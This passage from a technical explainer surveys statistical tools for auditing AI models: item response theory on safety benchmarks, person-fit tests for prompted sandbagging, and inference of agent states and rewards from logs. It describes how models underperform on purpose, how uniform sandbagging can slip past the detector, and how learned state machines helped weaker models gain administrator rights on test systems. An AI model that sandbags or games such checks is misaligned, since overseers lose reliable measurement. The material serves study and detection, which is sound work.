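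When very few models attempt an item, its estimated discrimination can be infinite. Suppose four models with abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 attempt the same item once each. There is a 57% chance that some pass, some fail, and every model that passes is more able than every model that fails. A steeper curve always fits such a perfect split better, so the estimated discrimination has no upper limit. Perfect splits become rarer as models are added, but among thousands of items, some will come close to a perfect split by luck. An analyst who keeps the items with the highest estimated discrimination will keep many of these.

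Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much of the apparent discrimination was luck. They collected the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks totalling 5,255 items. They split the models into two random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of that discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

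The remedy is regularisation, which here means adding priors that pull extreme item parameters towards ordinary values. With priors, the selected items kept 68% and 76% of their apparent discrimination in the other half of the models. That is a large improvement, but discrimination was still overestimated.

Capability estimates can also be wrong because of the method used to fit them. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared two classical estimators, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, with two scalable ones, variational inference and a neural network. The comparison covered 18,000 simulation conditions, with item parameters and ability distributions taken from six widely used language-model benchmarks. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable estimators could handle them,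 but gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. An analyst should therefore check the number of models and the spread of their abilities before trusting a fit, even if the benchmark has many items.

The spread matters because an item's difficulty is hard to estimate if no model's ability is near it. Suppose 25 models have an ability of −2 and another 25 have an ability of 2, and they all answer two items with discrimination 2, one with difficulty −0.5 and the other with difficulty 0.5. The weak models nearly always fail both items and the strong models nearly always pass both. On average, the results for the two items differ by only one answer in each group, although their difficulties are one unit apart.

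Fitting can fail even with data from many models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) used results from 2,211 models on a public leaderboard, and mirt, a standard program, failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks. Such programs have trouble with items that nearly every model answers the same way, which are common in AI benchmarks because some questions are extremely hard and others have leaked into training data. The paper's own method handled all six benchmarks. In its simulations, another popular program, py-irt, produced much less accurate estimates than the other methods, so an analyst can't assume that estimates are accurate just because the program finished.

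### One score for several traits

A precise estimate can still be misleading if the items measure different things. In the safety study, "ability" means a tendency to give the response that a benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request or answering truthfully. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one such ability per benchmark for 134 models with complete scores. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They gave the three factors these names:

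- *Refusal strictness.* HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, are at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other.
- *Truthfulness.* This factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, although Do-Not-Answer is meant to test refusals.
- *Contextual harm.* This factor combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark.

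The third factor is the least certain. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the study scored by matching strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. In an analysis of individual items, one standard criterion favoured two factors, while predictions for held-out models improved up to four, though the fourth factor helped only slightly. The researchers treat only the existence of at least two factors as firmly established.

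The first factor shows why an average score can hide how a model behaves. Ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). A model that refuses everything would score 100% on HarmBench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, and a model that answers everything would do the reverse, so both would average 50%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores made the combined ranking of models easier to reproduce from a short test. With 25 well-chosen items, the correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But the reversed score measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything would come top on it, and the new combined ranking is not a better ranking of safety. The researchers say that any combined score depends on a judgement about how much each kind of error matters.

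### Answers that do not fit the estimated ability

So far the models have been answering in their usual way. A model that sandbags, or otherwise behaves differently under test, may leave traces in the pattern of its answers. A person-fit statistic measures how unusual the pattern is for a test-taker of the estimated ability. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the model passes item $j$ and 0 if it fails, and let $p_j$ be the predicted chance of a pass. The statistic in the safety study is

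$$l_z=\frac{\sum_j (x_j-p_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\left(\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\right)^2}}.$$

The person-fit statistic l_z is the log-likelihood of a model's answers minus its expected value, measured in standard deviations. A large negative value means the model failed items it should have passed and passed items it should have failed.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten easy items and a 30% chance of passing each of ten hard ones. If it passes nine easy items and three hard ones, $l_z$ is 0. If it passes five easy items and seven hard ones, the total is still 12, so the one-parameter model gives the same ability estimate, but $l_z$ is −5.0.

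Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic on 196 HarmBench items. They told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The researchers call this sandbagging, although the models were concealing a willingness to comply with harmful requests rather than a skill. The extra caution applied to all items, to the model's weakest category of harm, or only to items with a trigger phrase. They set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 models not given this instruction.

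| Extra caution applied to | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| The weakest category only | 28 of 31 |
| Items with a trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 |
| All items | 11 of 31 |

For selective sandbagging, the test caught at least 80% of runs under each of three prompt styles, but each style had only 10 or 11 runs per table row. The lowest rate, 8 of 10, has a 95% interval of about 49% to 94%.

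Because of the false-positive rate, a flag is also weak evidence of sandbagging by itself, though it is a reason to examine the model. If 2% of the audited models were sandbagging selectively, about one flag in six would be correct. The other flags would be on honest models with unusual patterns of answers, perhaps because of specialised training or a judge's mistakes.

Uniform underperformance mostly passes the test for the same reason that the crashed runs went unnoticed. If an AI lowers its log-odds of success by 1 on every item, the one-parameter model fits its answers as well as it would fit those of an honest AI whose ability is 1 unit lower. Detecting the change requires an earlier estimate of the AI's ability, from a time when it was behaving normally.

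In the experiment, uniform caution changed the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, in the direction of more refusals. Selective caution changed it by 0.24 to 0.35. Comparing a 40-item test with the earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of the runs in each row of the table. However, when both tests are used, either one can wrongly flag an honest model.

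A change in ability can have an innocent cause, such as an update to the model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one hosted model's TruthfulQA results differed on 33.6% of items from results collected two months earlier, when ordinary variation would account for about 2%. Comparison with an earlier estimate also fails if the model was already underperforming at the time of that estimate. The models in the experiment were following a prompt, and the researchers did not test a model trained to avoid detection.

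### Sensitivity to wording

A model's score also depends on how the questions are phrased. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, write the result on question $i$ as

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's average success over all natural wordings of the question, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the wording $x_i$ that the benchmark uses, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. One wording per question can't separate the first two terms, because adding 5 points to $\theta_i$ and subtracting 5 from $s(x_i)$ predicts the same results. Over many questions, the wording effects would cancel out if they were independent. But the questions in a benchmark often share a style, so a model that copes badly with that style loses points throughout.

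Jo and Wilson tested seven small open-weight models on eight tasks, using the original questions and reworded versions. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points. The direction of the difference varied by model. On a task about rhyming words, the original wording lowered a Llama model's score and raised a Qwen model's and a Gemma model's, which can change their ranking. They also found this bias in the larger GPT-4.1.

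Jo and Wilson's remedy is to reword each question several times and average the results. This requires deciding which rewordings count as natural, and answers to different wordings of the same question are not independent. If those answers have a correlation of 0.5, then 100 questions with ten wordings each provide about as much information as 180 independent answers, not 1,000. They therefore resample whole questions when they calculate intervals.

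### Items that change difficulty across languages

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models separately to each language version of two benchmarks. They used results from 102 AI models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and from 103 on Global MMLU, a general knowledge test, in seven.

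The order of difficulty of the mathematics problems was moderately stable across the 11 languages, with an overall agreement of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. German and Russian had a rank correlation of 0.72, but French and Telugu had only 0.19. Discrimination was much less stable, with an overall agreement of 0.19. Random halves of the models gave similar item parameters within each language, so the small number of models is probably not the main reason for the differences between languages.

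The usual rule for choosing informative items favours high discrimination, but using discrimination to choose items can make a short test's rankings match the full benchmark less closely. When Dhar and colleagues chose half of the Global MMLU items using only the difficulties from the two-parameter model, the rankings of held-out models had a median correlation of 0.93 with those from the full benchmark. When they also used discrimination, the correlation fell to 0.83.

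Dhar and colleagues then looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when an item is harder or easier in one language than the general difference between the languages predicts. Suppose an English item has difficulty 0, and its Swahili version has difficulty 1 after adjusting for that general difference. A model with ability 0 would solve the Swahili item 27% of the time, but the English calibration predicts 50%. They traced much of the instability to particular items like this, which evaluators could remove or recalibrate.

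The adjustment used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks changed least across languages as a fixed reference. This can detect an item that shifted more than the others, but not a shift shared by all of them. If poor translation made every item harder in Swahili by the same amount, the ranks would stay the same, and the fit would underestimate the models' ability in Swahili.

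## Can an agent's internal state be inferred from its actions?

An item response model assigns an agent one ability level for a whole test, but an agent's state can change within a single run, as when it finds a fault, loses track of it or changes its plan. Before inferring that state at a given step, an analyst has to decide which of three meanings of "state" to use, because each needs different evidence.

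- *A summary of the past that predicts what comes next.* "Has just seen a failing test" is a state in this sense. The evidence is accurate prediction on runs that the analyst did not use to build the summary. The summary is complete if knowing more about the past would not improve the predictions.
- *A belief or goal attributed to the agent.* "Thinks the tests are locked" is an example. Accurate prediction is not enough here, because different beliefs can lead to the same action. The analyst needs situations in which the candidate beliefs would lead to different actions, and a behavioural model that links belief to action.
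- *The activations of the agent's network.* These are the numbers that the network's layers compute as it processes text. The evidence is a recording of them, which requires access to the model. A log of actions contains none.

### Progressing or stuck

A hidden Markov model (HMM) assumes that the agent is always in one of a few unseen states, that the next state depends only on the present one, and that each log entry depends only on the state at that step. If $z_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $y_t$ is the log entry, the probability of each state after a new entry is

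$$p(z_t\mid y_{1:t})\propto p(y_t\mid z_t)\sum_{z_{t-1}}p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\,p(z_{t-1}\mid y_{1:t-1}).$$

Suppose the states are "progressing" and "stuck", and both are equally likely at the start. At each step the agent stays in its current state with probability 0.9. A step produces an error with probability 0.2 if the agent is progressing and 0.7 if it is stuck.

1. The first step produces an error. The weights are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for stuck and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for progressing, so the probability of stuck is 0.35/0.45, or 0.78.
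2. The agent may change state before the next entry. The probability of stuck falls to 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.72.
3. The second step also produces an error. The weights are 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.51 and 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the probability of stuck rises to 0.90.

If the second step had succeeded, the probability that the agent was stuck would have fallen to 0.49. However many errors follow, this probability never rises above about 0.96, because there is always a chance that the agent has only just recovered. Later entries also change the estimate for earlier steps. The probability that the agent was already stuck at step 1 rises from 0.78 to 0.90 after a second error, or falls to 0.62 after a success.

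In practice the analyst has to estimate the probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 from the log, usually by expectation-maximisation. The evidence for hidden states is that errors cluster. In this example, 45% of all steps fail, but 56% of steps that follow an error fail. However, errors would also cluster in a log that mixes easy and hard tasks, even if no agent ever changed state. One mistake can also directly cause the next, because a language-model agent rereads its own errors, and the HMM assumes this doesn't happen.

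### States without names

A fitted HMM estimates parameters for each state but doesn't identify what the state represents. One fit may give state 1 a 20% failure rate and state 2 a 70% failure rate, while another gives the reverse with exactly the same likelihood. Statisticians call this label switching. If a program averages over a posterior that covers both labellings, each state appears to fail 45% of the time. Sorting the states by failure rate solves that problem, but it doesn't justify calling the state with the higher rate "stuck", because an agent that was deliberately trying many quick guesses might also fail 70% of the time.

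Two states are harder to tell apart when they give the same probabilities for everything the agent does next. Suppose "stuck" covers both an agent that is confused and one that has found the fault but is sandbagging. Either agent fails 70% of the time and returns to progressing with probability 0.1. Any given log is then as probable for one agent as for the other, so more entries of the same kind cannot distinguish them. A hint that gives away the fault might distinguish them, since a confused agent would probably use it.

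### State machines built from traces

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use recorded actions as the states. Their method builds a finite-state machine, a diagram of states joined by arrows, in four steps:

1. Reduce each message to a label, such as "search", "edit" or the name of the tool it calls.
2. Arrange the runs in a tree, so that two runs share a branch for as long as their labels agree.
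3. Merge all the points in the tree that the same label leads to. In a run that goes search, edit, search, execute, the two searches become one state, and a loop appears between search and edit.
4. Drop any arrow that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The machine has one state for each label plus a starting state, giving it 7 to 43 states on twelve public datasets. Because the state is just the last label, the machine predicts almost exactly as well as a table of how often one label follows another. On five datasets, knowing the state reduced the average uncertainty about the next label from 2.44 bits to 0.93, roughly from a choice among five equally likely options to a choice between two. A regression that also used earlier steps reduced it to 0.73 bits, so the last action summarizes the past well but not completely.

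Cho and colleagues also fitted HMMs with the same number of states as the machine, and these replayed the traces about as well. They prefer the machine because its states have names, but the states are named after recorded actions, so fitting the machine does not involve inferring anything hidden.

The state machine can still help to predict failure. For each run, Cho and colleagues measured how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were in that state, how many errors occurred, and how unusual its transitions were. A classifier trained on these features gave failed runs a higher risk score than successful ones 70% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset. On runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, it did so 80% of the time, compared with 72% for simple statistics such as length. Its advantage was only 2 points over features of the whole action sequence.

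A monitor built for the same study looks for repeated cycles while a run is still going. On SWE-agent, it reached an F1 score of 0.904 about a third of the way through. Flagging every run would score slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84% of those runs fail.

### Does the machine describe the model or the task?

Cho and colleagues used customer-service runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each of three sets of tasks, they built one machine from all four models' runs and measured its replay fitness, the share of a run that the machine can follow before reaching a step for which it has no arrow. The fitness was 1.000 for every model. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the machine more than the language model does.

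The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because the machine already contained arrows from all four models. Machines built from only one model's runs are a better test. They replayed the other models' runs with an average fitness of 0.962 to 0.990, which is still high. An obvious explanation is that the task requires some actions to come in a certain order, since an airline agent has to look up a reservation before changing it, whichever model is running.

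However, fitness measures only whether an arrow exists. An agent that retries 90% of its failed calls and one that retries 10% could both score 1.000. Models may therefore still differ in how often they take each arrow. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) found such differences among coding agents. A classifier using patterns of actions attributed unseen runs to the correct agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing.

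Some of that accuracy comes from the scaffolds, since the agents used four different ones, one of which follows a fixed procedure. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a scaffold, were the hardest to tell apart. But Claude 4 used the same scaffold and was among the easiest to recognise, with about 60% of its transitions going from reading one file to reading another. The transition frequencies therefore contain information about the model, although a habit of reading many files describes its behaviour and does not reveal a belief.

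Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, combine successful runs from different language models to infer the task's structure. In one of their examples, an agent setting up a cloud server creates a network, then a switch and a security group in either order, and finally the server. Their method models each step as a choice among the actions whose prerequisites are complete, with a small chance of any other remaining action to allow for noise in the log. It then computes a posterior distribution over which steps must come before which.

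The method can only show that two steps are independent if the runs include both orders. If every agent created the switch first, the analyst couldn't tell whether the task required that order or the agents just shared a habit. Runs from several models help because their habits may differ.

### States that differ in what follows

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) also learns a state machine from traces, but it can separate two moments that have the same label. A language model first reads all the runs and proposes categories for the actions and their results. It then merges categories that mean the same thing and labels every step. The Alergia algorithm arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges two points only if what follows them looks statistically alike. An edit after a failed test and an edit after a passed test can therefore remain separate states if the agent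 behaves differently afterwards.

Learning a state machine comes closer to inferring something hidden, since its states can carry information from earlier steps that the current label leaves out. It also needs more data. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested the method on an agent that tried to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux systems, with 20 runs on each and at most 20 turns per run. For one system, the learned machine had 57 states, but the runs contained at most 400 turns, or about seven observations per state on average.

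On another system, the agent listed its permissions, which showed that it could run any command as administrator. It took control at the next step in only 30% of cases and otherwise explored further. If each of the 20 runs passed through that state once, the 95% interval around 30% would be about 15% to 52%. The labelling model classified the permissions as exploitable, but the agent may not have noticed that they were. It may also have noticed and decided to check first, and the state machine would have the same arrows in either case.

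Lopez-Miguel and colleagues then used the machines to guide weaker language models by suggesting one action at a time. Ministral 14B's success rate rose from 1 in 60 runs to 23, and Ministral 8B's from 3 to 17. This shows that the machines contain useful information about how to break into these systems, but not that their states match anything in the original agent. A list of commands that had worked before might also have helped, and the experiment did not include one taken directly from the traces.

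### Recognising a goal from part of a run

An analyst who has a list of candidate goals can ask how well each goal predicts the actions so far. Let $\pi_g$ be the policy of an agent with goal $g$. Then

$$P(g\mid \text{actions so far})\propto P(g)\prod_t \pi_g(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The answer depends on where the policies come from. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Walking east is an efficient start for both, so a method that assumes efficient routes can't distinguish between them when the person sets off east. But this person likes to reach the shop through a park to the north. Suppose they start east on 10% of trips to the shop and 60% of trips to work. With equal priors, if they start east, the probability that they are going to work is 0.6/0.7, or 86%.

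GRAIL learns such habits by training a separate policy for each goal on demonstrations by agents known to have that goal. It compares the actions in a new, unfinished run with the actions each policy would take, and outputs the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference. It does not give a probability for that goal.

Elhadad and colleagues tested three ways of learning the policies in a small grid world where the agent made unnecessary turns. The baseline used reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The table gives average F1 scores over ten recognition tasks.

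| Candidate goals | Share of run seen | Baseline | Direct imitation | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

All three versions beat the baseline with six goals, but none did with two goals and little of the run visible. The scores varied a lot between tasks, and each goal had only seven training runs and three test runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

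Elhadad and colleagues don't have to separate an agent's reward from its rationality, because the goals of their demonstrations are known. But GRAIL always chooses from a fixed list of goals, even if the agent is doing something that isn't on the list. Demonstrations from a coding agent told to pass the tests by any means would also be a poor guide to an agent that had acquired that goal in training and pursued it more discreetly.

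### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Someone who stops visiting a café may have stopped liking it or may believe it has closed. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations in a simulator. Its artificial pedestrians have fixed preferences among 24 places in six categories, such as food. All the places are open, but each pedestrian may believe up to five are closed. On each trip, a pedestrian picks a category, then a place in that category it believes is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest path.

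A neural network receives ten of a pedestrian's past trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences from the past trips, and their beliefs from how the recent trips differ from the past ones. It then uses both estimates and the current path to predict the destination. During training, the simulator supplies the true preferences, beliefs and destinations. Doering and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming behaviour alone would identify these.

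The network predicts destinations fairly well. Halfway through a trip, it predicts the right place 36% of the time, slightly more often than a Bayesian method that uses the pedestrians' movement rule. It is much worse at estimating which places a pedestrian believes are open. It labels 76% of places correctly, but labelling every place open would be right at least 79% of the time, because each pedestrian believes at least 19 of the 24 places are open. Its F1 score on the places believed closed is 33%, while labelling every place closed would score roughly 20% to 34%, depending on how many closures each pedestrian believes in.

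Doering and colleagues also edited the network's estimates to see whether its predictions changed sensibly. Replacing the inferred preferences with a strong preference for one category raised the predicted probability of that category by 34 percentage points on average. Editing the estimated beliefs so that the pedestrian believed the destination was closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because pedestrians in the simulator never choose a place they believe is closed. A version of the network with no estimate of belief predicted destinations almost as accurately. Accurate prediction of actions is therefore poor evidence that a model has inferred the agent's beliefs.

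In a stricter test, Doering and colleagues made the same edits to the simulated pedestrian and let it choose again. The network's new prediction matched the pedestrian's new choice in 6% to 22% of cases, most often when the edit changed preferences. This is better than chance with 24 places to choose from, but too unreliable to predict how a particular individual would respond to new information.

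### Reading one model's text with another model

Developers of the most capable language models usually do not release the models' activations. In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead feed transcripts of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol to three open observer models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B, whose activations they can record. At each step, they compare the observer's activations just before a tool result arrives, just after it, and at the start and end of the next response.

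Two of the measures are easy to interpret. Update size is how far the observer's activations move when the observer reads a tool result. Consistency is whether two successive results move them in the same direction. When different observers read the same runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, their consistency scores had rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 after adjusting for the task. Their update sizes agreed much less, so that measure depends heavily on which model is reading.

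Agreement between observers does not show that they have detected GPT-5.6 Sol's internal state. Let $x$ be the text of a run, $z$ the source model's hidden state and $h(x)$ the observer's activations. The observer computes its activations from the text alone, so

$$p(z\mid x,\,h(x))=p(z\mid x).$$

Once the analyst has the text, the observer's activations add no information about the model that wrote it. If two models wrote identical text, one honestly mistaken and the other sandbagging, the observer's activations would be identical for both. Different observers may agree simply because they all read the same text, in which, for example, the same error message appears several times in a row.

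The observer's activations could still be useful because they may make patterns in the text easier to find. An observer that has learned from a great deal of writing might represent signs of confusion that a simple count of errors would miss. Researchers could test this by using an open model as the source, recording its activations, and checking whether the observer's activations predict them on new runs. Du and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the internals of GPT-5.6 Sol.

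To help the open models solve more tasks, the researchers compared each model's activations as an observer of successful and failed runs, turned the difference into a single direction, and added it to the same model's activations before each response. On the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, Qwen went from 30 solved to 35, Gemma from 18 to 23 and GPT-OSS from 3 to 9. A simpler version that did not use the measures to select steps solved 32, 22 and 6, so the measures account for between one and three extra tasks per model. The runs used to find the direction came from the same set of tasks as the test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to new tasks. The improvement is evidence about the open models, because those are the models whose activations the researchers changed.

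Running the text an agent processed through a model with the same weights reproduces the agent's activations, apart from small numerical differences. The log has to contain everything the agent processed, including its instructions and any private reasoning, and developers often withhold the reasoning. To work out which activations represent a belief or goal, the analyst also needs examples in which the agent's belief or goal is already known.

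## How can an inferred value be checked when the true value is hidden?

Researchers can give a test agent a known goal and see whether a method finds it, but nobody knows the true value for the system they want to understand. They can still try to prove an estimate wrong. Tests on simulated data can show that the estimator computes the wrong answer, and new logs can show that the model describes the agent badly. A wrong value can pass both checks if it predicts the same behaviour as the true one. To rule out such a value, researchers have to test the method on systems with known goals or change the agent's situation.

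### Recovering simulated values

In simulated recovery, the analyst chooses a true value, generates a log from it, fits the model to that log and compares the estimate with the chosen value. Cong and colleagues did this for their graders' abilities, and the comparison of item response estimators did it under 18,000 conditions.

Simulated recovery can reveal ambiguity as well as programming errors. For example, the behaviour of the agent described earlier, which needs approval before it can deploy code, fits both $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the analyst simulates an agent with $R_2$ but fits its log under the convention that waiting is worth 0, the program will return $R_1$, however long the log is. Recovery will look perfect if the analyst simulates only rewards that follow this convention, so the simulations should include every kind of reward the agent might have.

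Testing an inference program on a single simulated case, where the true value is known, can mislead. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A quantity has a standard normal prior and a true value of 0, and the program sees one measurement of 2.1 with a standard error of 1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71. (The paper gives 0.5, which is the variance.) Its 80% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and misses the true value, so the correct program appears to fail. A faulty program that sets the prior and measurement variances to 10 instead of 1 appears to pass, because its posterior has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24, which makes the interval wide enough to contain the true value.

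### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration avoids this problem by repeating the exercise with many true values:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a log from that value.
3. Fit the model and draw, say, 99 values from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below the true value. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program computes the posterior correctly, every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely, because the true value and the posterior draws have the same distribution given the log. With 400 simulated logs and 20 equal bins, each bin should hold about 20 ranks.

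The shape of the histogram shows what is wrong with the posteriors. If they are too narrow, the true value often lies outside them and the ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, the ranks gather in the middle. If the draws are too low on average, the ranks are too high.

This check would expose the approximation in *The Alignment Auditor*, which ignores correlations between reward weights. In the earlier example of two features that always rise and fall together, the approximation gave each weight a standard deviation of 0.10, when the correct value was 0.71. About 330 of the 400 ranks would fall in the two end bins, instead of the expected 40.

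The original version of the check can't detect a program that ignores the log and returns the prior. Such a program still produces a flat histogram, because the true value and the draws both come from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, 2022) solves this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, such as the probability of the simulated log under each value. The true value usually makes the log simulated from it more probable than a random draw from the prior does, so the faulty program would produce too many high ranks.

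Even a program that passes may be unreliable for an unusual agent. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for each true value. In the example with one measurement, a correct 95% interval contains a true value of 3 only about 41% of the time, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. This matters in an audit, where unusual agents are often of most interest.

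Talts and colleagues stress that simulation-based calibration checks only the computation. An IRL program can pass the check and still infer the wrong reward if the real agent's mistakes do not follow the noisy choice rule, because the simulated agents all followed it.

### Predicting the log and predicting new runs

A posterior predictive check compares the real log with logs simulated from the fitted model. The analyst repeatedly draws a value from the posterior, uses it to simulate a log of the same size, and calculates a statistic. If the real log's statistic is far outside the simulated range, the model fails to capture some feature of the real log.

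The statistic should be one the fit did not already match. In the search-and-submit example, the agent submitted a repair after 80 of 100 searches and stopped after the other 20. Simulated logs will also average about 80 submissions, because the program fitted the rewards to reproduce that number. But suppose the searches were spread evenly over four repositories and all 20 stops occurred in one. The simulated logs would have about five stops in each repository and almost never 20 in one. The agent must be responding to something about that repository that the model leaves out.

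Held-out prediction checks a model by fitting it to some runs and using it to predict others. This helps catch a model that has fitted chance features of one log. The method can also test predictions for new tasks, as has been done with measurement layouts, which are models of capability.

Neither check can distinguish two values that predict the same behaviour. $R_2$ is $R_1$ after potential shaping, so the two would get the same score even on a million held-out decisions in the same environment.

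*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar case on a 3×3 grid. Two rewards, Path and Cliff, lead to the same route when every move works. If the agent can slip, the best route under Cliff shifts to the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 rather than risk falling off a cliff and losing 4. An analyst who trained an agent on each reward on a grid without slipping could wrongly conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

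### EPIC, a distance between rewards

When researchers know the true reward, they can compare it directly with the inferred one. If they do this by correlating the two, shaping distorts the result. Over the four transitions of the approval example, the correlation between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is only 0.30, although they rank every policy in that environment identically.

Correlating the returns of whole runs has a similar flaw when runs start in different states, because shaping adds a different amount for each starting state. In a simulation of a point moving along a line, Gleave and colleagues found that this method put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

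Their own measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes the shaping first. It replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently. If someone adds a potential to a state, the averages change by an amount that cancels it. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

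$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22, no correlation gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

In the approval example, with both states and both actions equally likely in the averages, the calculation for asking under $R_2$ is −0.614 + 0.5 × 3.693 + 0.307 − 0.5 × 1.693 = 0.693.

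| Transition | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_1$ adjusted | $R_2$ adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and get approval | 1.39 | −0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wait without approval | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Deploy | 1.39 | 5.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wait with approval | 0 | 2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Ask and get no reply | 1.39 | −0.61 | 0.69 | −1.31 |

The adjusted rewards agree on the first four rows, which are the transitions in the original environment, so the EPIC distance is 0. If requests get no reply, the last row replaces the first. The correlation then falls to 0.26 and the distance rises to 0.61. Whether EPIC detects the difference therefore depends on which transitions are used.

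Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards learned for a task in which a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. They calculated each distance using transitions from an agent acting at random. They then trained new agents on each learned reward and scored them on the true reward, both in the original maze and in a maze with the wall moved.

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
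|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", written by hand | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance was associated with good performance, even in the changed maze. The AIRL learners that trained alongside the rewards had done well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. The rewards apparently worked on the states those learners visited but not on the states a new agent visited while training.

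The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The random agent rarely went there, so the distance between the two rewards was only 0.02. Adding transitions from an expert, which often got round the wall, raised the distance to 0.40.

A drawback of wider coverage is that EPIC's averages include state transitions that never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data.

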